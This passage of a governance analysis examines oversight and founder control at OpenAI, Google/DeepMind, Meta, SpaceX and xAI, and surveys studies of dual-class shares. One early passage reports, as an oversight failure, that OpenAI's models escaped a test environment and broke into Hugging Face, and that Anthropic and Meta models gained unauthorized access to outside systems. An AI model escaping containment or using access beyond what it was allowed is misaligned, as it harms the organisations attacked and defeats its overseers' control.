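Musk asked a court to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman. The suit was worth $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Musk sued as an early donor, though by then he also owned a competing AI company. He lost on May 18, 2026, because he had filed too late, and no appeals court had changed that result by early December.

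The trial produced the best public evidence so far that the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. That is encouraging, but it means the committee has not yet had to prevail in an open dispute over a release the company badly wanted. Taylor's testimony was less reassuring. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

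Within weeks, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the break-in.

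Decisions about such tests seem to be the safety committee's responsibility, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew of the earlier warnings. The incident suggests that a few part-time directors can miss a great deal. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had its own chief executive or any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The incident does not prove that commercial pressure overrode safety. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

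The attorneys general had also required the Foundation to have a second director who served only on its board by late October 2026. In July the Foundation instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies are significant OpenAI customers. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and may observe the company's board but not vote on it. His appointment meets Delaware's condition. California's version refers to a "current" director, so a new one may not fit its exact wording, but he serves its purpose better than a reassigned existing director would have.

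### Dilution and the plan to go public

The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI shrinks whenever the company sells new shares to others. The often repeated figure of 26% was its stake on the day the recapitalization closed. By mid-2026, after further fundraising, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which implies a holding of about 23.5%. A 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion.

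Dilution costs the Foundation money but does not reduce its power to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N stock. It does make it slightly easier for shareholders to remove directors. With the Foundation's stake at 23.5%, holders of about 87% of the other stock would have to vote against a director whom the Foundation supported, down from 90%.

OpenAI will probably sell many more shares. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) said the company "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the capital it needs. Later that month, news outlets reported that it might wait until 2027 and hold out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Shares in SoftBank, which expected its OpenAI holding to reach about $65 billion by October, fell as much as 13%, according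 to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*.

In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and gave a different reason, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment." Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, noted that the expected date had been 2027 for months while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. Altman may still be sincere about safety, since the Hugging Face attack came between the first reports of a delay and his remark. But OpenAI was already considering a delay for financial reasons, so the delay is weak evidence that it will make sacrifices for its mission.

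OpenAI has not published the share classes or voting terms it would offer the public. Altman has said that a nonprofit will still govern the company after it lists, and that the mission will come before the share price. Asked what would happen if missed profit targets pushed the price down, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." Dina (2026) also reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* that Altman owns no direct equity, so he has no founder's block of votes and his position depends on the Foundation's board.

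Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. Nothing in the California memorandum ends them when the company goes public, but OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to change the terms. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see that happen if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors would then be using the pressure that removed the cap against the nonprofit's control.

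## Google's founder shares and DeepMind's attempt at independence

When Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, took the company public in 2004, the public bought Class A shares with one vote each. Page, Brin and other early holders kept Class B shares with ten votes each and the same claim on profits.

### The founders' reasons

Page explained the plan to prospective investors in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*. He argued that outside pressure too often tempts companies to give up long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He also wanted to make a takeover harder, since hostile bids had been common in media and technology. His models were the publishers of The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, which used dual-class shares. He thought this structure had allowed them to keep up serious reporting through bad quarters.

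Page acknowledged that new investors in Google would "have little ability to influence its strategic decisions through their voting rights." He also noted that academic studies disagreed about whether dual-class structures lower a company's share price.

He also claimed that Google had "a responsibility to the world" and that the dual-class structure "helps ensure that this responsibility is met." But the structure only gave votes to Page, Brin and other insiders, and nobody outside that group gained any power to hold them to that responsibility.

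### How few shares are enough

Suppose the founders own a fraction *e* of all the shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The founders then cast 10*e* votes for every 1 − *e* cast by others:

founders' share of the votes = 10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*)

They have half the votes when 10*e* equals 1 − *e*, so *e* is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. With 5% of the shares they would have 34% of the votes, and with 15% they would have 64%.

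The real figure was lower because other early holders also had ten-vote Class B shares. Before the company added nonvoting stock, Page and Brin had 56% of the votes on about 15% of the equity, according to 9to5Google's *Controversial Google stock split going ahead in April after shareholder lawsuit settled*. Their voting power had grown since the listing, when they and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, together had 37.6% of the votes. Class B shares become one-vote shares when their owners sell them, so the founders' proportion of the votes rose as other early holders sold.

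### Shares with no vote

Google used stock to pay staff and buy companies, and issuing new one-vote shares diluted the founders' votes. In April 2012 it proposed a new Class C with no votes. Each shareholder would receive one Class C share for every share already held. Google could then use Class C stock for pay and acquisitions without diluting the founders' votes. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, Page defended the plan much as he had defended the original structure, as a way to keep the freedom to focus on the long term.

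Shareholders approved the plan that June, which was a formality because the founders held a majority of the votes. Only about 12.7% of the Class A holders outside the company supported it. According to Fortune's *The truth about Google's stock split* (2013), a Massachusetts pension fund sued, alleging that the founders and the board had breached their duty to shareholders. The two sides settled in June 2013, just before a trial that Liedtke (2013) wrote could have reflected poorly on Google.

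In the settlement, which a Delaware judge approved in October 2013, Google agreed to tighter limits on how the founders could transfer their Class C shares. Without them, the founders could sell those shares and keep all their votes. Google also promised to compensate Class C holders if their shares were worth less than the voting stock after a year. Page and Brin would also qualify for that money, as Associated Press' *Settlement approved in Google stock split lawsuit* (2013) noted.

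Lee's *Protecting Public Shareholders* (2015) argued that the settlement had probably failed to make the deal fair. The shareholders' lawyers received $8.5 million in fees. Daniel Fischel of the consulting firm Compass Lexecon (2013), an economic expert who supported Google's side, had concluded, however, that the underlying plan's terms were at least as good for Class A holders as those of other companies that had issued nonvoting or low-vote stock. The settlement gave outside shareholders no additional votes. Google issued the new shares in April 2014, and Meta later proposed nonvoting shares of its own.

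By April 2026 Page and Brin had 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, which became Google's parent company in 2015. Their Class B stock made up about 6% of Alphabet's shares, below the 9.1% in the formula. This was possible because 45% of the shares were Class C, which has no votes. Class B as a whole had 59% of the votes, but would have had about 43% if every Class C share carried one vote.

### Shareholder votes on AI

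At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders voted on ten shareholder proposals, including four about AI. The board opposed all ten, and none passed. The table gives the results from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis, along with the vendor's estimate of the vote excluding Class B holders.

| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
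| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |

The estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. If some did not, support among outside shareholders was lower than the last column shows.

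The founders' votes therefore defeated the proposal for equal voting, but the AI proposals would probably have lost without them. Some investors may have withheld support because they knew that nothing could pass, or because they disliked the particular requests. Still, the results don't justify assuming that Alphabet's outside shareholders are eager to restrain its AI work and that only the founders are stopping them.

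The board replied that it already oversees AI, pointing to its directors' technical knowledge and a new Risk and Compliance Committee. That committee covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). On misinformation, the board cited Google's AI Principles, published commitments that the company had rewritten the year before.

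### DeepMind asks for its own guardians

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $400 million in 2014. DeepMind's founders, who included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, wanted some protection from their new owner. 9to5Google, summarizing a report in The Economist's magazine *1843*, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create.

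Google had formally conceded a lot, but the board's main power would begin only when somebody decided that DeepMind had built AGI, so for years Google gave up nothing in practice.

DeepMind's leaders later sought legal separation from Google. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward making the laboratory independent again, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years. These details come from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as described in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The founders also suggested giving DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, because they believed no single company should control such powerful technology.

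Google ended the talks in April 2021, as The Wall Street Journal first reported in *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. Ethical review of DeepMind's work would pass to a board of mostly senior Google executives, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Most of the reviewers would therefore answer to the company that wanted to use the work.

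DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned it and paid for its large losses, and Hoffman's $1 billion would not have lasted long. OpenAI raised the same amount from Microsoft and sought more within two years.

No public evidence suggests that Alphabet's outside investors blocked the separation, and they could not have outvoted Page and Brin if the founders had wanted it. But the founders were not entirely free to act, because Alphabet's directors owe duties to all its shareholders, and giving away a valuable laboratory could have led to another lawsuit like the one over Class C shares. A sale at a fair price would have been easier to defend, but DeepMind would have had to find a buyer willing to pay that price and then let the laboratory run independently.

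Sifted reported that DeepMind kept much of its everyday freedom until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to compete better. In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind engineers said the parent company was gradually absorbing the laboratory. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

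Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced the same day that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He said the new company might make decisions that were "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests," according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Page had promised Google's shareholders similar freedom in 2004, but after 27 years at Google, Dean expected to find more of it elsewhere. His independence will also be limited, because Google will be an investor in Discovery Loop and its cloud supplier, the same two roles that gave Microsoft influence over OpenAI.

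### The weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was developing AI to analyze drone footage for the American military under a program called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and dozens resigned. The employees won a commitment that Google's shareholders had never obtained when the company published its AI Principles that June.

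The *AI Principles* listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The pledge did not rule out other military work, and it gave no one outside Google the power to enforce it.

Google removed the list in February 2025. In a post titled *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, including on national security. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

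More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, spent months trying to get the laboratory to keep its commitment against autonomous weapons. He resigned in June, and wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that nearly all the senior people he asked for help declined. Some of DeepMind's London staff have begun a union drive, but Google has declined to recognize it voluntarily.

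Google's defenders can fairly say that it changed its mind for reasons many people share. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, and a company that believes democracies need advanced AI for defense may see helping them as part of its responsibility to the world. Google also says in *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) that the revised principles still guide its work.

Even on that reading, the founders' votes did nothing to preserve the pledge. Page and Brin could keep or drop it without fear that shareholders would remove them, and they may have had little to do with the decision to drop it. They still owe legal duties to other shareholders, and the 2013 settlement restricts their transfers of stock, but those limits protect investors and don't oblige the founders to honor a promise about weapons.

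An independent DeepMind might not have kept the pledge either. Hassabis had spent years seeking protection from Google, but he co-wrote the post explaining why the pledge had to change.

### What Google's money bought

The best argument for Google's structure is that it let the company be patient. Google covered DeepMind's losses for years while its scientists worked on problems with no obvious product. One result was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helped Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper win a Nobel Prize in 2024. While OpenAI was testing advertisements, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he felt pressure to put them in his own AI products. He said he felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions."

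It is hard to know how much of that patience came from the founders' votes and how much from Google's profits. Microsoft has no founder supervoting shares, yet it funded OpenAI through years of losses. Alphabet earned $132.2 billion in 2025, so it could afford a lot of research under almost any voting structure.

But Alphabet's spending on data centers and other capital projects rose 74% in 2025, to $91.4 billion. In June 2026 the company offered investors about $18 billion of Class A and Class C stock and $16.75 billion of preferred stock that will later convert into those classes, according to its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). It also arranged to sell $10 billion of stock to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Much of the combined proceeds could go to AI infrastructure. A separate program allowed Alphabet to sell up to $40 billion more stock over time, mostly to cover taxes on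 employees' stock.

The $18 billion sale barely changed the balance of votes. At June's prices, Alphabet could sell roughly $270 billion of one-vote shares before Page and Brin fell to half the votes, provided they kept their own shares. It could sell any amount of non-voting Class C shares without reducing their control. Investors seemed hardly to mind the lack of a vote. Berkshire paid $351.81 for each share with a vote and $348.20 for each without, a difference of about 1%.

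## Founder voting shares at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13.4% of Meta but casts 60.6% of its votes. Most of his stock is Class B, which carries ten votes a share, while the public holds Class A, which carries one. He can elect every director on his own (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*).

Outside shareholders have objected to Zuckerberg's voting control for years. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, proposed nonvoting shares much like Google's. More than 70% of the disinterested shares voted against the plan, but Zuckerberg's votes carried it, according to *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (Libbey, 2026). Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial.

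In 2019 a proposal to give every Meta share one vote failed, although an estimated 83% of outside shareholders' votes supported it. Such figures have to be estimated because Meta does not break its results down by share class. A 2026 shareholder proposal asked it to start doing so, and the investor coalition ICCR (2026) posted a notice stressing that this would not change the voting structure.

### The 2022 cost cuts

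Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Advertising revenue was shrinking, and Zuckerberg was spending more than $10 billion a year on the metaverse, a set of virtual worlds that people enter through headsets. On October 24, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned well under 1% of Meta, published an open letter to Zuckerberg titled *Time to Get Fit*. Two days later Meta forecast higher spending for 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day.

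On November 9, Zuckerberg announced 11,000 layoffs, about 13% of the staff. He called 2023 the "year of efficiency" and cut another 10,000 jobs that March. The company met some of Gerstner's requests much more fully than others.

| What Gerstner asked for | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | The number of employees fell 22% |
| Cut capital spending from $30 billion a year to $25 billion | Capital spending fell from $32 billion to $28 billion |
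| Spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse | The metaverse division's loss rose from $13.7 billion to $16.1 billion |

Gerstner could not have forced any of this, and his letter may have mattered less than it seemed at the time. Meta had frozen hiring in September, before he wrote it. Amazon and Microsoft, whose founders had no supervoting shares, also laid off thousands of people that winter. Zuckerberg said he had hired too many people because he had expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last.

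The falling share price probably influenced Zuckerberg. Meta pays its staff partly in stock, so a lower price makes it harder to keep them. He was also the largest individual shareholder and lost more money than any other individual. Outside shareholders could not outvote him, but their pressure seems to have worked where he could be persuaded that he was wasting money. It failed on the metaverse, the project he cared about most, which a board that answered to those shareholders might well have stopped.

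The founder's votes did not protect the public in this episode. In September 2022 Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms in new products, although Zuckerberg could have kept the team as easily as he kept the metaverse project.

### AI spending overtakes Meta's cash

Meta did not need investors' money in 2022, but by late 2026 it did. In the third quarter its revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, but it spent $2.12 billion more cash than it brought in, its first shortfall in more than a decade. *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* (Almazora, 2026) also reports that Meta expected capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for the year.

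The shortage of cash also threatened Zuckerberg's share of the votes. Meta regularly issues stock to its employees, which dilutes his share, and for years it offset this by buying back Class A shares. Gerut shows that the buybacks more than made up for the new stock, since Zuckerberg's share of the votes rose from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. Meta spent $26.3 billion on buybacks in 2025 but then made none for four quarters, while it recorded $21 billion of stock pay in the first nine months of 2026.

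In May 2026, Meta's managers showed the board forecasts that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that fall. Zuckerberg told a committee of directors that he would not support any large sale of stock that reduced his voting power. Both details come from *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026), a close reading of Meta's filing.

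### What new shares do to a founder's votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 13 with ten votes each, and the other 87 carry one vote each, so the founder casts 130 of 217 votes. The company then sells 20 new shares.

| | Founder's share of the profits | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 13% | 59.9% |
| After selling 20 one-vote shares | 10.8% | 54.9% |
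| After selling 20 nonvoting shares | 10.8% | 59.9% |

The founder's claim on profits shrinks by the same amount whether the company sells one-vote or nonvoting shares. But he loses his voting majority once the company has sold about 43 one-vote shares, whereas it can sell any number of nonvoting shares without reducing his share of the votes.

Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. If it had sold $95 billion of stock with one vote per share at October's price of $625, his share of the votes would have fallen only to about 59%.

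Zuckerberg did have other reasons to worry about his majority. He has pledged Meta stock to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, his family's philanthropic organization, and each Class B share becomes a one-vote share when he sells it. California was also about to vote on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, which could have forced him to sell billions of dollars' worth of stock. Still, he was refusing to give up a few percentage points even though his majority was in no immediate danger and his own managers said the company needed the money.

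### Eight months of bargaining

Meta's board gave the negotiations to a special committee of three directors: Robert Kimmitt, a former ambassador; Charlie Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive; and Tony Xu, the chief executive of DoorDash. They met 33 times and at one point discussed resigning. They asked for a sunset clause that would eventually end Zuckerberg's voting control, but he refused.

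In August, Zuckerberg asked for a dividend of 20 nonvoting Class C shares on every existing share, plus a pay package. Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, reports that the committee called the request "excessive." If he had been free to sell all the new shares, he could have sold about 95% of his stake in Meta and kept all his votes.

The two sides settled on one Class C share for each existing share. Zuckerberg may immediately sell 20% of his Class C shares, which make up a tenth of his whole stake, without losing any votes. The other 80% are "stapled" to his voting shares, so he must sell or convert a voting share for each one he sells. He promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. Any further Class C dividends under the agreement depend on what Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) calls "extraordinary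 stock price targets."

That filing presents the plan as good for everyone. Meta could raise money, buy companies and pay staff without diluting any existing shareholder's votes, and it would not have to pay Zuckerberg a salary or stock awards. The committee also wanted to act before Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had taken much of the money available for AI.

The argument about money is reasonable, but the one about dilution is weak because ordinary shareholders gain almost nothing from preserving votes that can never outnumber Zuckerberg's. The stapling is a real concession, though, because it ties most of his fortune to his control. Without it, he could have sold half his stake and kept the same control over the company.

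Outside shareholders did not vote on these changes. Zuckerberg's holding companies, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the new charter by written consent on October 20, and Meta told the other shareholders afterward. California's voters rejected the wealth tax on November 3, but Zuckerberg's right to sell shares without losing votes stayed in the agreement.

### The money raised so far

On October 26, Meta launched its first sale of new stock since 2013 (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). The plan had three parts, and by early December Meta had not yet received most of the money.

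Meta first offered $22.5 billion of Class A stock, then raised the amount to $25 billion, or 40 million shares at $625 each. It used a forward sale, in which banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately. The company delivers new shares and collects the money later. Meta expects about $24.9 billion before expenses and has until November 19, 2027, to settle, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). This fixes the price early and postpones the small dilution of Zuckerberg's votes until Meta issues the new shares.

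Meta also offered $12.5 billion of preferred stock, which will convert into common stock on August 15, 2029 (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*). The largest part of the plan, up to $60 billion, would be Class C stock that Meta would sell gradually on the open market from early 2027. The enlarged Class A sale brought the whole plan to $97.5 billion.

Investors did not seem to mind Zuckerberg's control. Less than a week after Meta announced the Class C plan, they bought more Class A stock than it had first offered. Its chip suppliers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had expressed interest in up to $5 billion of the stock. Meta's shares fell about 1.4% on the morning of the announcement, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*, and the analysts it quoted worried about how much more money Meta would need.

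Meta's founder has kept control through the company's first big request for outside money. But Meta asked from a strong position, with $82 billion in cash and securities and a very profitable advertising business. A founder whose company would run out of money in six months would find it much harder to refuse investors' terms.

### Shareholders go to court

Two union pension and benefit funds and two individual investors sued in Delaware on October 27. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and the directors of approving unfair terms. Zuckerberg could immediately sell about $23.8 billion of stock, by their estimate. They say he "bullied" the committee by threatening to block any sale of voting stock and to leave California. They call the threat to leave empty, because the tax would have applied to anyone living in the state on January 1, 2026.

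The outcome of the case will probably depend on the committee. Since March 2025, Delaware law has protected many deals with a controlling shareholder if a properly independent committee approves them, even if other shareholders never vote. Meta stresses that its committee was independent and unanimous. The plaintiffs answer that Xu is a friend of Zuckerberg's and gave at least $2 million to a political committee fighting the tax. Xu had disclosed the friendship and said it would not affect his judgment. The committee's rejection of the 20-for-one dividend supports Meta, and its failure to get a sunset clause could support either side.

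The plaintiffs got some encouragement in October, when a Delaware judge in a similar case blocked a plan to preserve the founders' voting control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that shareholders had shown a reasonable chance of proving that the company's committee acted to appease the founders. Cloudflare has since won permission to seek an immediate review, so the order may not stand.

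Meta wanted a full trial before the new charter took effect on January 19, 2027, but the court refused and scheduled an injunction hearing for early January (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Meta then agreed not to issue Class C shares while the litigation continues. The court has combined ten lawsuits into one (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide*). The charter will still take effect in January, but the trial will not start until April (Dobler, 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*).

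Shareholders who could not win a vote have therefore delayed the largest part of Meta's fundraising until at least spring by invoking the founder's legal duties to them as investors. Those duties concern fair treatment and money, so a shareholder who thought Meta was building AI recklessly would find them much harder to use.

### xAI gives up its benefit status

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Nevada's records show that xAI had ended this status by May 9, 2024. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025.

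At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its promise to benefit humanity. No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change, although xAI announced a $6 billion funding round less than three weeks after that date. Musk may have seen no use for the status. It probably constrained him very little, since the public could not enforce it, but he was able to remove even that constraint without a public explanation.

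In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI with stock. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so he was in effect on both sides of the deal. SpaceX's other shareholders now owned part of an AI laboratory that was losing money fast and needed far more compute.

### SpaceX goes public

For years Musk argued that the stock market would be bad for SpaceX's mission of settling Mars. In a 2013 email to employees he wrote that if going public made success less likely, "we should not do so until Mars is secure." SpaceX went public in June 2026, before anyone had reached Mars. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that the listing broke records. AI was one of the main uses for the money.

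No outside investor could have forced Musk to do this. He changed his mind because he needed more capital than private investors could comfortably provide. The rule he set for himself in 2013 did not stop him, and he was free to decide alone what the mission required. He could argue that computing revenue will help pay for Mars and that the votes he kept protect the company from the short-term shareholders he used to worry about, and he may turn out to be right.

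SpaceX has two classes of stock: insiders' shares carry ten votes each, and the public's carry one. Musk reportedly kept more than three-quarters of the votes after the listing. His margin above half is much larger than Zuckerberg's, so SpaceX can sell a great deal of ordinary stock before it needs a nonvoting class to preserve his control.

SpaceX's shareholders also have less access to the courts. The company moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Texas now lets listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before they sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% would be $30 billion. SpaceX's rules reportedly require many shareholder disputes to go to private arbitration, which would make it hard to bring a class action like the one against Meta.

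Supporters of these limits say that lawyers bring many weak shareholder suits in the hope of a settlement, and that other shareholders bear the costs. The settlement over Google's Class C shares supports this argument. At Meta, however, only a lawsuit slowed the founder down.

### What binds the founder

A founder's own shares may be the strongest check on him. Zuckerberg lost a great deal of money in 2022 and cut costs soon afterward. If he sells all the Class C stock that the agreement lets him sell at once, his stake will fall from 13.4% to about 12%, which should hardly change his incentives. If the company later sells nonvoting stock, his stake could shrink much further. Each sale would leave him with less to lose from a bad decision without reducing his power to make it.

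That check also works only through profit, so it gives a founder a reason to stop wasting money but not to keep an expensive promise. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a long argument that releasing Meta's AI models openly was good for both Meta and the world. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it released. Safety and competition may both be good reasons for that change, but neither shareholders nor anyone else could have held him to the earlier position.

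People outside Meta have sometimes had more effect on it than its owners. Libbey reports that Meta has agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion over ten years to settle litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, with some payments depending on future conditions. Supervoting shares do not protect a founder from litigation. But the plaintiffs could sue only after the alleged harm, and the shareholders who will bear most of the cost had no power to change the policies that led to the lawsuits.

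## What large studies of dual-class companies found

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are famous because they succeeded, so they are a poor guide to the usual effects of founder control. Economists have studied hundreds of less famous companies with dual-class shares. They agree fairly well on how common the structure has become, but much less on whether it helps or harms shareholders.

According to Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026), whose count many other researchers use, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 (48%) had dual-class shares, as did 22 of the 59 companies outside technology (37%). In 2014, only three of 53 technology companies had them. The proportion rose to 14 of 38 in 2015 and has stayed above 23% since.

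Dual-class shares are most common among the biggest companies. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) analyzed 3,290 listings from 2000 to 2025 and surveyed earlier research. In 2025, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of newly listed technology companies. Since 1994, American exchanges have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' votes, so founders have good reason to secure extra votes before they go public.

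Founders may also have gained bargaining power. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov (2022) of nearly 6,000 listings. Dual-class companies controlled by founders rose from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, and founders got more control when private capital was plentiful. Cloud computing, which spread from 2006, reduced how much money software companies needed, and those companies then became much more likely to go public under founder control.

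There is little sign yet that founders who need hundreds of billions of dollars for compute are having to give up some control, as that logic implies they should. SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in its listing, and Musk kept firm control.

### Returns after listing

Ritter also followed companies that listed between 1980 and 2024, starting from the closing price on their first day of trading and continuing for up to three years.

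| | Companies | Average three-year return | Compared with the whole market | Compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

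When companies are compared with older ones of about the same size and ratio of book value to market value, the advantage of dual-class shares is large in technology but nearly disappears in other industries.

Some of the technology gap probably comes from when the companies listed. By Ritter's yearly counts, nearly half of the dual-class technology companies went public in 2015 or later, compared with 7% of the single-class ones. Almost a fifth of the single-class group listed in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble, compared with 13% of the dual-class group. A few very large successes can also raise an average across 309 companies.

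Good returns don't show that founder control is harmless. If investors expect a founder to waste money, they will pay less for the shares at the start, and their later returns may look normal.

### Votes, ownership and value

For that reason, many economists look at a company's value instead of its returns. They usually measure value with Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. A high q means investors expect the company to earn a lot from its assets.

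Tobin's q measures value to shareholders, so it is a poor guide to whether a company is keeping to its mission. If a founder used his votes to delay a profitable AI model for safety reasons, q would probably fall, and a study would count that against founder control. q might rise if he dropped an expensive promise. None of these studies measured whether companies kept their promises to the public.

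*Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) examined a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights, or claims on profits. Because these two shares varied separately, the researchers could estimate the effect of each. A company's value rose with insiders' share of the cash-flow rights and fell with their share of the votes.

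But founders who obtain extra votes differ from founders who don't, and those differences may also affect a company's value. Gompers and his co-authors tried to account for this by using traits that predicted dual-class shares but, they hoped, did not otherwise affect value, such as whether the company was named after a person. The estimates were similar but less certain. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the method worked, because a company named after a person probably still has a founder or family member involved, which can affect its value directly.

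The finding that companies are worth more when insiders own more of them was the only one that held in every version of the analysis. The evidence that insiders' extra votes do harm is weaker. If that is right, the limits on Zuckerberg's stock sales matter more to Meta's other shareholders than his exact percentage of the votes.

Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) studied how dual-class companies might lose value, using data on up to 503 of them from 1995 to 2003. The more insiders' votes exceeded their ownership, the less investors valued each dollar of the company's cash. Companies with a wider gap also paid their chief executives more, investors reacted less favorably to their acquisitions, and their large capital projects added less value. These are correlations, and the researchers did not claim to have established causation. Because they used the ratio of votes to ownership, their results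 could come from low ownership, high voting power or both.

### Young companies and old ones

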